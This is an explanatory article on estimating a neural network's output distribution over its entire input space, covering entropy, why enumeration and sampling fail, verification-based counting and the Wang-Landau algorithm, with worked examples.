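# The Distribution of a Neural Network's Outputs over All Possible Inputs

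## The histogram of outputs over all inputs

The output distribution of a neural network gives the number of possible inputs that produce each output value. A plot of it has output values on the horizontal axis and numbers of inputs on the vertical axis. The count includes every input the network could accept, which for an image classifier means photographs, scribbles and a vast number of images that would look like television static to a person. Physicists have long made the same kind of count for physical systems, calling it the density of states, and they developed many of the methods used to estimate it for neural networks. Its use on trained classifiers is recent. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a way to understand what a network does beyond the data people test it on.

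### Classifiers, logits and test sets

A classifier is a model that predicts a class. A binary classifier chooses between two mutually exclusive classes. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that sorts email into spam and not spam. Much of the work on output distributions uses a simpler binary classifier, a network that decides whether an image shows a 0 or a 1. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible grey levels per pixel.

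Such a network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right answer on most of a set of labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary function f that always maps the same image x to the same number z = f(x).

That number is the logit. It can take any real value, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability for one of the two classes:

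p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −5 gives 0.007. The logit z is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. With the usual cut-off at a probability of 0.5, images with positive logits are classified as "1" and those with negative logits as "0". People choose the cut-off, and changing it doesn't change any image's logit. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for a "1", for example, moves the cut-off to a logit of about 1.39. Logits are also easier to plot than probabilities, which crowd together near 0 and 1. For example, logits of 20 and 40 correspond to probabilities that agree to eight decimal places.

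Developers normally judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. MNIST has 2,115 test images of 0s and 1s, while the input space, the set of every input the model can accept, has 256^784 members. The test images are also not a random sample of that space, because they are all scanned and centred images of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues describe such a test set as a "very small and potentially biased subset" of the whole.

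Testing a small subset of inputs is good enough for many purposes, but a network with a perfect test score can still make errors, even when the input space is tiny. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained small networks whose computation can be converted into readable Python code. One task was to replace each symbol in a short sequence with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program scored 100% on its sampled test set, but returned six at every position when given seven copies of the symbol 4, an input within the lengths and symbols allowed in training. The code counted seven correctly, but no training example had required the answer seven, so seven was missing from the labels it could output.

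Lee and colleagues then ran another model with the same configuration on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. It got 42 wrong, about one in 8,000. A test set of 2,000 sequences picked uniformly at random would contain none of the 42 nearly four times in five.

Their check required the correct answer for every input, but the output distribution requires only the model and the input space. It records the model's outputs whether or not they are correct.

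### The definition

Write Ω for the input space. If an image has D pixels and each pixel takes one of N + 1 values, then Ω = {0, …, N}^D. For MNIST images, D is 784 and N is 255. The output distribution is

ρ(z) = Σ δ(z − f(x)), summed over every x in Ω,

where δ is 1 when the quantity in its brackets is 0, and 0 otherwise. In words: go through every input, run the model on it, and add one to the tally for z whenever the output equals z. Each input has exactly one output, so the tallies for all values of z add up to |Ω|, the number of inputs.

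Dividing by that total turns counts into shares, p(z) = ρ(z) / |Ω|. Liu and colleagues reach the same quantity by way of probability. Draw an input x from a distribution μ over Ω, run the network, and find the probability that z comes out:

p(z) = Σ p(z | x) μ(x), summed over every x in Ω.

The network is deterministic, so for each x, p(z | x) is nonzero for only one output. If μ is uniform, every input has probability 1/|Ω| and the sum is ρ(z) / |Ω|.

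The uniform μ is an assumption taken from statistical physics, where it is called the principle of equal a priori probabilities. It gives any one image of static the same weight as any one image of a handwritten 0. *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual defence, that every sample in the input space "holds equal importance". This can be disputed, and a different μ gives a different histogram for the same network.

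Logits are real numbers, and two images seldom have exactly the same one, so applying the formula literally would give mostly small, scattered counts. The solution is to count together all inputs whose outputs fall in a small range, called a bin, from z − Δz to z + Δz. From here on, ρ(z) means the number of inputs in the bin at z.

The counts in those bins can be absurdly large, too large for the ordinary number formats of a computer, which give out a little above 10^308. So people work with the entropy of a bin, the natural logarithm of its count:

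S(z) = ln ρ(z)

A bin with a single input has entropy 0. Differences in entropy correspond to ratios of counts, so a bin whose entropy is higher by 10 holds about 22,000 times as many inputs. Bin width has little effect on this scale, since halving it roughly halves each count and lowers each entropy by about 0.7. The name "entropy" comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a physical system, S = k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic arrangements that share some overall property. Here k is 1. Machine learning also uses "entropy" for a different quantity, which measures how uncertain a model's prediction is for a single input.

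### Counting white pixels

One classifier is so simple that its output distribution has a formula. Its inputs are images in which every pixel is black or white, and its output is the number of white pixels. An image is classified as bright if more than half of its pixels are white, so half the number of pixels is the decision threshold, as 0 is for a logit.

With 4 pixels there are 16 possible images. ρ is 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 for images with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 white pixels respectively, so 37.5% of the images have exactly two white pixels. In general, the number of images with k white pixels out of D is the binomial coefficient D! / (k! (D − k)!).

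The same arithmetic gives a very different result for images with 100 pixels, of which there are 1.27 × 10^30. Counting these images by their number of white pixels is the same as counting the outcomes of 100 coin tosses by their number of heads. *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (OpenStax, 2016) tabulates the counts.

| White pixels | Number of images, ρ | Share of all images | Entropy, S |
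|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 8% | 66.8 |
| 60 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.1% | 64.8 |
| 75 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^−7 | 53.8 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^−17 | 30.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 7.9 × 10^−29 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 0 |

About 96% of the images have between 40 and 60 white pixels. The 17 trillion images with exactly 90 white pixels make up only about 1.4 in 10^17 of the total. A histogram of these shares shows a hump in the middle and nothing visible on either side. Plotting entropy instead gives a smooth arch that falls to 0 at both ends, which makes the rare outputs visible.

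The coin version of the sum assumes that the coins are fair, which anyone can check by tossing them. For images, we stipulate the matching assumption, because cameras and scanners don't set pixels at random.

Real networks have no such formula, but the distribution for a tiny one can be worked out by hand. In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) consider a network with two inputs, each a whole number from −3 to 3, which makes 49 possible pairs. Each of its two hidden units adds the inputs together and replaces a negative sum with 0, and the output is the sum of the hidden units. Because negative sums become 0, the output is 0 for all 28 pairs whose sum is 0 or less, which is 4/7 of the input space. The other 21 pairs give outputs of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, with counts of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

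When the same two inputs can be any real numbers between −3 and 3, Zhang and Wiklicky find that the share of outputs at 0 drops from 4/7 to 1/2, because a sum of exactly 0, which 7 of the 49 whole-number pairs had, now has probability zero. The weights are the same in both cases. The output distribution therefore depends on the input space as well as the network, and quoting it without the input space is a mistake.

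### Quantities that resemble it

Readers may confuse the "output distribution" with the class probabilities that a model gives for one input. An image with a logit of 2 gets probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for the two classes, but it adds just one count to the histogram, in the bin at 2. The confusion is worse with language models, because people often use "output distribution" to mean the probabilities of the next word.

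A histogram of outputs on a test set comes closer, since it has the same horizontal axis and uses the same model, but its different inputs can give it a very different shape. Suppose the test set for the 100-pixel counter consisted of photographs of the night sky, each with two or three white pixels. The test histogram would have two bars, at 2 and 3. The output distribution would still peak at 50, and its bins at 2 and 3 would hold 166,650 images out of about 10^30. The test histogram would be the better guide for someone who will only photograph the night sky.

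The density of the training data describes how probable each kind of input is in the process that generated the examples. It is a function of the input x, and it exists before anyone trains a classifier. Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same digits share one training density, but their output distributions will generally differ. The two ideas are more closely related for language models, because the output can itself be an estimate of density. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes z to be the negative log-likelihood of a text, which measures how improbable the text is under the model. ρ(z) still counts inputs, in this case the token sequences whose negative log-likelihood is z (a token is a word or piece of a word).

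The last of these look-alikes has the same name in physics and often the same algorithm behind it. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2025), in *Density of States in Neural Networks*, count settings of the weights. They fix a set of labelled training examples and, for each possible number of mistakes E, count how many settings of the weights make exactly E mistakes on it. With f replaced by the error count and x by the weights W, the formula looks identical:

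g(E) = Σ δ(E − E(W)), summed over every weight setting W.

The simplest network Mele and colleagues consider is a perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, with each weight either −1 or 1. A perceptron with 100 weights has 2^100 possible settings, or about 1.27 × 10^30, which is also the number of possible images with 100 black or white pixels. Mele and colleagues found that when the task is to tell MNIST 0s from 1s, with equal numbers of each, g peaks in the middle, meaning that more settings get half of the examples wrong than any other fraction. The curve is symmetric because reversing the sign of every weight reverses every answer. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) similarly sorts weight settings by their accuracy on training and test data together.

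A count over weights gives information about a learning task, such as how rare good solutions are, but almost none about any particular trained network, which adds only one to g(E). For ρ(z), the weights are fixed and the inputs vary.

### The proposal to use it on trained networks

In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu and colleagues object that researchers evaluate networks on predefined subsets of inputs: test images like those in training, images of an unfamiliar kind, or adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network fail. A network in open use can receive inputs that belong to none of these subsets. The full input space contains all of these inputs, along with images that no person would recognise as anything.

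So they propose to obtain the histogram over the whole input space and keep a sample of the inputs in each bin, so that a person can see what kind of image the network gives a logit of, say, −20. Their pilot covered only binary classifiers. They sketched in advance the histogram they might expect from a network that separates 0s from 1s, with a tall peak at a logit of 0, where the network is undecided about static, and a much lower peak on each side.

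They claim in their abstract that the output distribution over the entire input space "captures the complete input-output mapping relationship" of a network. In their introduction, they make the narrower claim that the histogram gives a complete picture of the number of inputs mapped to certain output values. The narrower claim restates the definition of ρ(z), while the claim in the abstract goes beyond it.

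## Why enumeration and random sampling fail

The direct way to get an output distribution is to run the network on every possible input. This works when inputs are tiny. Liu and colleagues did it for a toy classifier of 5 by 5 black-and-white images, which they made by cropping, shrinking and thresholding MNIST digits. There are 2^25 such images, about 34 million, and they ran the classifier on all of them to get a correct histogram for checking their faster method.

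Enumeration becomes impossible soon after that. The table below assumes a computer that runs the network on a billion inputs per second, which is generous for all but very small networks. Two rows are about text. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257^5 sequences of five tokens.

| Input | Number of possible inputs | Natural logarithm | Time to try them all |
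|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 image, black or white | 3.4 × 10^7 | 17.3 | 0.03 seconds |
| Eight decimal digits | 10^8 | 18.4 | 0.1 seconds |
| 7 × 7 image, black or white | 5.6 × 10^14 | 34.0 | 6.5 days |
| 8 × 8 image, black or white | 1.8 × 10^19 | 44.4 | 585 years |
| Five GPT-2 tokens | 3.2 × 10^23 | 54.1 | 10 million years |
| 28 × 28 image, 256 grey levels | 10^1888 | 4,347 | over 10^1871 years |
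| 1,024 GPT-2 tokens | 10^4814 | 11,085 | over 10^4797 years |

Each extra black-or-white pixel doubles the number of images to test. At a billion images per second, testing every 7 by 7 image takes about a week, while testing every 8 by 8 image, with 15 more pixels, takes about six centuries. For MNIST images, the natural logarithm of the number of possible images is 784 × ln 256, or about 4,347. *OMNIINPUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares this input space with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10^81. Even if every one of those atoms had tested a billion images per second since the Big Bang, together they would have covered only about one part in 10^1780 of the space.

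The figure of 4,347 also limits the histogram of any MNIST classifier. An occupied bin holds at least one input and at most the whole input space, so the entropies of two occupied bins can't differ by more than 4,347. Liu and colleagues report that, for one of their classifiers, inputs with a logit of 18 are rarer than those at the peak by a factor of e^5500, which is impossible as a ratio of counts. Their curve may still slope in the right direction, but its scale is wrong.

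### How far random draws reach

Random sampling has trouble with rare outputs, but it can measure common ones even when the input space is huge. A pollster needs about a thousand respondents whether the country has a million people or a billion. Similarly, ten thousand random images would show fairly accurately which logits are common.

Suppose a fraction p of all inputs falls in some bin. Random sampling then hits that bin once every 1/p draws on average. After 1/p draws, the chance of having hit it at least once is about 63%, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/p draws.

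Estimating p takes more draws than hitting the bin once. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, work out how many. Score each draw 1 if it lands in the bin and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √((1 − p)/p). Averaging N draws divides that by √N. To come within a fraction ε of the true p, with a probability of at most δ of missing, it is enough to have

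N ≥ (1 − p) / (p δ ε²)

For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2,000/p draws. This is a conservative figure, and a few hundred divided by p would usually be enough. But for any fixed accuracy, the number needed still scales as 1/p.

Drawing a billion random inputs per second for the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, would give 4.4 × 10^26 draws, which is about e^61. So if the peak bin holds a sizeable share of the inputs, sampling would probably never find bins more than about 61 units of entropy below it. Even for the 100-pixel counter from the previous section, the all-white image lies 67 units below the peak and would have about one chance in 3,000 of appearing in that many draws.

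The entropies of MNIST images can span up to 4,347 units, so 61 units is 1.4% of the possible range. Better hardware hardly helps, because the range that sampling covers grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. A million times as many computers would add 14 units, and using all 10^81 atoms for computation would bring the total to about 248.

None of these draws would be a picture of a digit. In a typical image of a handwritten digit, around 600 of the 784 pixels are black or nearly black. The probability that a random image has at least 600 pixels in the darkest tenth of the grey scale is about e^−968.

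That fact about the inputs does not by itself determine the histogram of outputs. In principle, a network could map static evenly across its full range of logits, and random sampling would then easily recover the whole histogram. Whether a network does this depends on how strongly its output responds to individual pixels.

### Why random images tend to get similar outputs

The average brightness of an image is a simple function to start with. A pixel that takes each value from 0 to 255 with equal probability has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of 73.9. Averaging 784 independent pixels divides the standard deviation by √784 = 28, which reduces it to 2.6, so about 99.7% of all possible images have an average brightness between 119 and 136. Bright and dark pixels cancel out, so nearly every image looks the same grey from a distance.

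Mathematicians call the general phenomenon concentration of measure. A function of many independent quantities that doesn't depend much on any one of them is nearly constant over most of its domain. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, makes this exact. Let f be a function of independent pixels, and suppose that changing pixel i alone can never change f by more than c_i. Then for a random image x and any distance t,

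P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ c_i²)

For average brightness, each c_i is 255/784, or about 0.33, and the sum of their squares is 82.9. MNIST digits are mostly black, with an average brightness of about 33, which is 94 below the middle. Setting t = 94 in the inequality shows that the share of images that far from the middle is at most e^−212. This bound is loose because McDiarmid's inequality uses only the range of each pixel. A calculation with the actual distribution gives a share of around e^−800 for images as dark as the digits.

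Suppose that changing any one pixel moves a classifier's logit by at most 0.1. The squares of these limits sum to 7.84 over the 784 pixels, so at most one image in 60 billion has a logit 10 or more away from the average. For a distance of 20 the bound is e^−101, so even e^61 uniform draws would almost certainly find no such image, though a test set of real digits could easily contain some.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that a single pixel can move the logit by at most 0.1. If a pixel can move it by 1, the bound for a distance of 10 exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. Some functions don't concentrate at all. For example, a classifier that checks only whether the top-left pixel is brighter than 127 splits the input space exactly in half. Trained image classifiers combine evidence from many pixels, which favours concentration, but small changes to an image can also swing their outputs,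 which weakens any guarantee of this kind. The inequality also doesn't give the position of the peak. The average logit over static could be 0 or −50, and we have to run the network to find out.

### Counting without trying every input

An exact method might still avoid enumeration, as the formula for the pixel counter does. For real networks, verification tools can prove a fact about a whole region of inputs without checking each point. A typical verifier takes a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and returns yes or no depending on whether every input in the region gives an allowed output.

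Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turn this into a counting problem. Given a network N, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, the task is to find

|{x : P(x) holds and Q(N(x)) holds}|

In their applications, Q describes something unsafe, and they divide the count by the number of inputs that satisfy P to get a "violation rate". But the definition works for any conditions P and Q. If P admits every image and Q requires the logit to fall in the bin at z, the count is ρ(z), so a fast solver would compute the output distribution one bin at a time.

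The exact algorithm calls an ordinary verifier repeatedly. It first checks whether the region contains any input that satisfies Q. If not, the region adds zero to the count. If so, the algorithm checks for an input that fails Q, and if there is none, it counts the whole region. If the region contains both kinds of input, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the process on each half. In the worked example, a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each with two decimal places, which gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 are violations.

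The method does well when large blocks of inputs behave alike and badly when the boundary between blocks is intricate. In the worst case, the boundary can be as intricate as a logical formula, which Marzari and colleagues use to prove that the problem is hard. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula is true. Each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or".

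Any such formula can become a network. The inputs are the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x. For each clause, add up its three terms and compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − sum)

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The network's output is the sum of the y values. With n clauses, the output is n exactly when every clause holds.

The formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)" has eight possible inputs. The first clause is false only when all three variables are false, and the second only when a is true and the other two are false. A network that counts satisfied clauses therefore outputs 2 for six inputs and 1 for the other two. This is the network's complete output distribution, and the number of inputs with output 2 is the number of solutions to the formula.

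The same correspondence holds for every formula. Determining whether the top bin is empty therefore solves 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting the inputs in the top bin solves the counting version of 3-SAT, which is complete for #P, the class of problems that involve counting such solutions. Counting for networks is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. No known algorithm solves #P-hard problems in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

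This is a worst-case result. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on digits to encode a difficult formula, and hardness proofs don't give a running time for any one network. But they explain why researchers have mostly stopped looking for a general exact method. Researchers have also moved away from exact methods for the related task of describing the set of inputs that produce a given output, which is called the output's preimage in verification research. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) cites the #P-hardness result and instead computes approximate descriptions that are correct with high confidence. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) also uses approximate preimages, to find the states where a learned safety certificate fails.

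### What size of network the counters can handle

Yes-or-no verifiers have improved a lot, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they start to struggle with networks of more than a few million neurons. Counting becomes impractical for much smaller networks, and its difficulty depends more on the number of inputs than on the number of neurons.

Marzari and colleagues tested their exact counter on random networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. It took three to four hours on networks with two inputs and hadn't finished after 24 hours on networks with five.

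Their approximate counter got further. It samples inputs that satisfy Q, cuts the region at their median so that about half lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the region is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count back up. A safety factor makes the estimate, on average, 2^β times too low. By Markov's inequality, the probability that one run overshoots the true rate is then less than 2^−β. The algorithm does t runs and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run overshot. The probability of error is therefore less than 2^(−βt), or about 0.8% with β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that fail Q gives an upper limit.

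This took about two hours for five inputs and produced intervals 4 to 5 percentage points wide. It took about four hours on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons.

An interval in percentage points is useful for judging how often a controller errs, but nearly useless for a histogram that spans thousands of units of entropy. When Marzari and colleagues checked a property that no input violates, the interval for one network ran from 0 to 2.26%. For an MNIST classifier, 2.26% of the input space would be about 10^1886 images, so the same interval would fit either an empty bin or one with an entropy of 4,343. The sampling step also has the 1/p problem, because it looks for suitable inputs by drawing uniformly. If it finds none, the guarantee still holds, but the cuts are random and the estimate gets worse.

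Newer tools are faster but still limited in the number of inputs they can handle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes, prove some of them safe and others unsafe, and add up the probability of each kind. They assume that inputs follow a bell curve, but the probabilities would be added up the same way for a uniform distribution. On nine ACAS Xu networks, after less than seven minutes each with parallel computing, boxes with a total probability of 1.5% to 7.6% remained undecided. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the undecided probability rose to between 8% and 65%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case their method "still suffers from the curse of dimensionality".

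*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) handles image-sized inputs by covering a much smaller region of the input space. Many neurons replace negative values with 0, so the method splits the problem according to whether a neuron's value is above or below 0. Once that is settled, the neuron is a simple linear function. The method was tested on networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each. The better version for fully connected MNIST networks settled every test case within two minutes when there were two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 57% of them when there were ten layers of 1,024. But the task in each test case was to decide whether the network keeps its answer at least 95% of the time when a little random noise is added to one correctly classified image. That leaves out practically all of the input space, and it only shows whether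 a probability meets a threshold, whereas a histogram needs a count.

The approximate counter best suited to entropies works on binarized networks, in which every neuron outputs a single bit, so the whole network translates into a logical formula. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, count the formula's solutions by random halving. They add a random parity condition, for instance that an odd number of some chosen bits must be 1, which removes about half of the solutions. They keep adding conditions until few enough solutions remain to list. If 20 conditions leave 37 solutions, the estimate is 37 × 2^20, or about 39 million.

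With Yang and colleagues' settings, the result has at least an 80% probability of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, and repetition can raise that probability. A factor of 1.8 is an error of only 0.6 in entropy, however rare the solutions are. A plot of entropy needs this kind of guarantee, which neither uniform sampling nor an interval in percentage points can give for rare outputs.

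They ran the counter on 960 problems and obtained counts with machine-checked certificates for 827, while an exact counter solved 424. The problems again concern the neighbourhood of a given input, here the number of ways to change the network's answer by flipping a few of the input's bits. Binarizing an ordinary network first doesn't get around the restriction to binarized networks, because the conversion generally changes which inputs violate a property, as Marzari and colleagues point out.

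## Density of states and the Wang-Landau algorithm

Physicists face the same counting problem with materials. A magnet's behaviour at different temperatures depends on how many arrangements of its atoms have each energy, but there are far too many arrangements to list or to cover with random draws. So physicists developed random walks that move towards rare energies. Liu and colleagues adapted one of the most widely used, the Wang-Landau algorithm, to neural networks.

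### Inputs as configurations, logits as energies

The Ising model, a standard simplified magnet, is a square grid of "spins" that each point up or down. A configuration is one complete assignment of spins, so a configuration of a 5 by 5 grid is in effect a 5 by 5 black-and-white image. Each pair of neighbouring spins adds −1 to the energy if the two point the same way and +1 if they don't. The density of states g(E) is the number of configurations with energy E. Liu and colleagues match these terms with those for a classifier:

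| Physical system | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Configuration x | Input x |
| Energy E(x) | Logit f(x) |
| Density of states g(E) | Output distribution ρ(z) |
| Entropy S(E) = ln g(E) | Entropy S(z) = ln ρ(z) |

The problems in the two columns are mathematically identical. In each, a function assigns one number to every member of a finite set, and the task is to count how many members get each number. An algorithm that needs only the function's values can therefore run on either problem.

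Physical energies tend to be much simpler and more symmetric than a trained network's logit. In the Ising model, flipping one spin affects only the pairs it forms with its four neighbours, so the energy changes by at most 8, and a few additions give the new value. On a grid with even sides, g(E) equals g(−E), so half of the curve gives the other half. The lowest energy is also known in advance, and only the all-up and all-down configurations have it. A trained network generally has no such symmetry. Finding out how much a change to one pixel moves the logit requires running the network again, and nobody knows beforehand how high the logits go or which bins are empty.

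In physics, a configuration with energy E occurs at temperature T with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Configurations with the same energy are therefore equally likely, and a physicist who knows g(E) can calculate the average energy or the heat capacity at any temperature. No such law governs the images that a classifier receives. An image of static and a handwritten 0 may have the same logit but very different chances of being among them. The analogy provides methods for estimating ρ(z), but it doesn't show that ρ(z) is as informative about a network as g(E) is about a magnet.

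### Metropolis sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples by a random walk, in which each input is a small change to the one before. The oldest version is the Metropolis algorithm. Give every input a positive weight w(x), and suppose the aim is to visit inputs in proportion to their weights. From the current input x, propose a new input x′, for instance by flipping one randomly chosen pixel, and accept it with probability

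A(x → x′) = min(1, w(x′) / w(x))

The walk always accepts a move from x to an input with a higher weight, and it accepts a move to an input with a third of x's weight with probability 1/3. If it rejects the move, it stays at x and counts x as visited again.

To see why this works, suppose that the walk already visits inputs in proportion to their weights, and that its proposals are symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to propose x′ from x as x from x′. Moves from x to x′ then occur at a rate proportional to w(x) × min(1, w(x′) / w(x)), which equals the smaller of w(x) and w(x′). Moves from x′ to x occur at the same rate, so the proportions don't change. Physicists call this condition detailed balance. If some chain of proposals also connects every input to every other, the walk approaches the right proportions from any starting point. The walk uses only ratios of weights, so it doesn't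 require their total.

The weights determine which outputs the walk finds. With equal weights, it accepts every move and samples uniformly, which brings back the 1/p problem. Physicists usually choose w = e^(−E/kT), the weighting found in nature, but this concentrates the walk on a narrow range of energies.

For the 100-pixel counter, weighting each image with k white pixels by 9^k makes each pixel white nine-tenths of the time. The walk then spends more than 99% of its steps on images with 80 to 100 white pixels. Images with exactly 50 white pixels make up 8% of the input space but would appear about five times in 10^24 steps. Covering all the outputs would take a series of runs with different weights.

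A distribution with two peaks is harder to sample, because a walk that moves in small steps has to cross the gap between them. Fugao Wang and David Landau, in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states* (2001), measured such a gap in the ten-state Potts model, a relative of the Ising model in which each site takes one of ten values. At a certain temperature, ordered and disordered configurations form two equal peaks in the distribution of energies. On a 200 by 200 grid, energies between the peaks are about a billion times less common than those at either peak, so an ordinary walk would practically never cross.

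### Making every output equally common

Both problems disappear if each input has the weight 1/ρ(z), where z is its output. A bin with ρ(z) inputs then has a total weight of 1, whatever its size, so the walk visits all bins equally often and a plot of its visits is flat. Written with entropies, the weight is e^(−S(z)), and the acceptance probability for a move from bin z to bin z′ is

min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′)))

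For the 100-pixel counter, about 1% of the steps in such a walk fall in each of the 101 bins. If it starts at the all-black image and flips one random pixel at a time, it takes about 45,000 steps on average to reach the all-white image. Uniform sampling would take about 10^30 draws.

The difficulty is that these weights require ρ, which is the unknown. Multicanonical sampling, which Bernd Berg and Thomas Neuhaus introduced in the early 1990s, finds them by repetition. It runs a walk with a guess for S, counts the visits H(z) to each bin, corrects the guess, and runs again. Weigel, Riedel and Zierenberg (2024), in *Machine Learning the Density of States*, give the correction as

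new S(z) = old S(z) + ln H(z) + constant

If a bin gets twice as many visits as the others, its estimated entropy goes up by ln 2 relative to theirs, and the next run visits it half as often. The weights stay fixed within each run, so the usual Metropolis theory applies.

The initial guess for the density of states doesn't have to be very good. *Efficient sampling using Macrocanonical Monte Carlo and density of states mapping* (2024) used a predicted density of states with fairly large errors at low energies. The walk still covered the whole energy range, and correcting the prediction with the walk's visit counts made the next histogram much flatter.

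Without a good initial guess, progress is slow. Suppose a run visits the outermost bin discovered so far a million times and weights the inputs beyond it in the same way. We can then expect the run to find bins up to about 14 units of entropy further down, because ln 1,000,000 is 13.8. A histogram spanning the full 4,347 units available to MNIST images could take about 300 such runs. For Potts grids of up to 100 by 100 sites, Berg and Neuhaus avoided this problem by extrapolating from smaller grids, but a trained classifier has no smaller versions to extrapolate from.

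### The algorithm step by step

Wang and Landau proposed correcting S after every step of the walk. The program keeps two histograms. S(z) is the current estimate of the entropy, and H(z) counts visits. Both start at 0 in every bin. A number called ln f, which starts at 1, sets the size of the corrections.

1. From the current input, in bin z, propose a small random change that leads to an input in bin z′.
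2. Accept it with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′))).
3. Find the bin where the walk now is, whether or not it moved. Add ln f to S and 1 to H in that bin.
4. Every few thousand steps, check whether H is flat. Wang and Landau call it flat if no bin has fewer than 80% of the average number of visits. If it is flat, halve ln f, set H back to 0 everywhere, and keep S.
5. Stop when ln f falls below a chosen limit, such as 10^−8, which takes 27 halvings.

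Each visit to a bin raises its estimated entropy, which makes another visit less likely. The walk therefore leaves the common outputs quickly, even though S starts out completely wrong. The first corrections have size 1, so the walk can build up an estimated entropy difference of 4,000 between two bins by visiting one only about 4,000 more times than the other. Later stages use smaller corrections to remove the roughness left by the large ones.

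Here is how a run might begin for the counter with 4 pixels, starting from the all-black image. The last column lists S for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 white pixels.

| Step | Proposed change in white pixels | Chance of acceptance | Result | S after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | accepted | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | accepted | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 1 | accepted | 0, 2, 1, 0, 0 |
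| 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 | accepted | 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 2 to 3 | 1 | accepted | 0, 2, 2, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 3 to 2 | e^(−1) = 0.37 | rejected | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |

At step 6 the walk tries to return to a bin that it has visited more often, and the penalty makes this less likely.

The true counts are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Once S matches them, the walk accepts a proposed move from one white pixel to two with probability 4/6 and always accepts the reverse move. It then spends a fifth of its time in each of the five bins, because at those proportions the flows between neighbouring bins balance. From an image with one white pixel, three of the four possible flips lead to two white pixels, so the upward flow is 1/5 × 3/4 × 4/6 = 1/10 per step. From an image with two white pixels, two of the four flips lead back to one, so the downward flow is 1/5 × 2/4 × 1 = 1/10. Between zero and one white pixel, the flow is 1/20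 in each direction.

### From a flat histogram to actual counts

The same reasoning works for any function. Suppose that S has stopped changing. The walk is then an ordinary Metropolis walk with weights e^(−S), and it visits bin z in proportion to ρ(z) e^(−S(z)). If the visits are equal across bins, this product is the same number C everywhere, so

S(z) = ln ρ(z) − ln C

A flat histogram therefore means that S is correct up to an additive constant. The constant is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every value of S changes no acceptance probability.

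The known size of the input space fixes it. The counts must add up to |Ω|, so the program adds

c = ln |Ω| − ln Σ e^(S(z))

to every bin, where the sum runs over all bins. Suppose that the 4-pixel run ends with entropies of 70.00, 71.39, 71.79, 71.39 and 70.00. After subtracting 70, their exponentials are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, which add up to 16, the number of possible images. The constant is therefore −70, and the estimated counts are correct.

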